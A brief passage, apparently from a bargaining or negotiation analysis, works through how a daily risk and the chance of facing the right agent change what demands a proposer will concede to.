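At the earlier daily risk of 1%, the other three figures in the first case support a demand of 8 for about a week after the check and a demand of 6 for about 40 days.

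A responder should also leave some margin for disagreement about these figures. If the proposer in the first case puts the chance of facing the right agent at 0.87 instead of 0.90, it will no longer concede to a demand of 8 but will still concede to 7.
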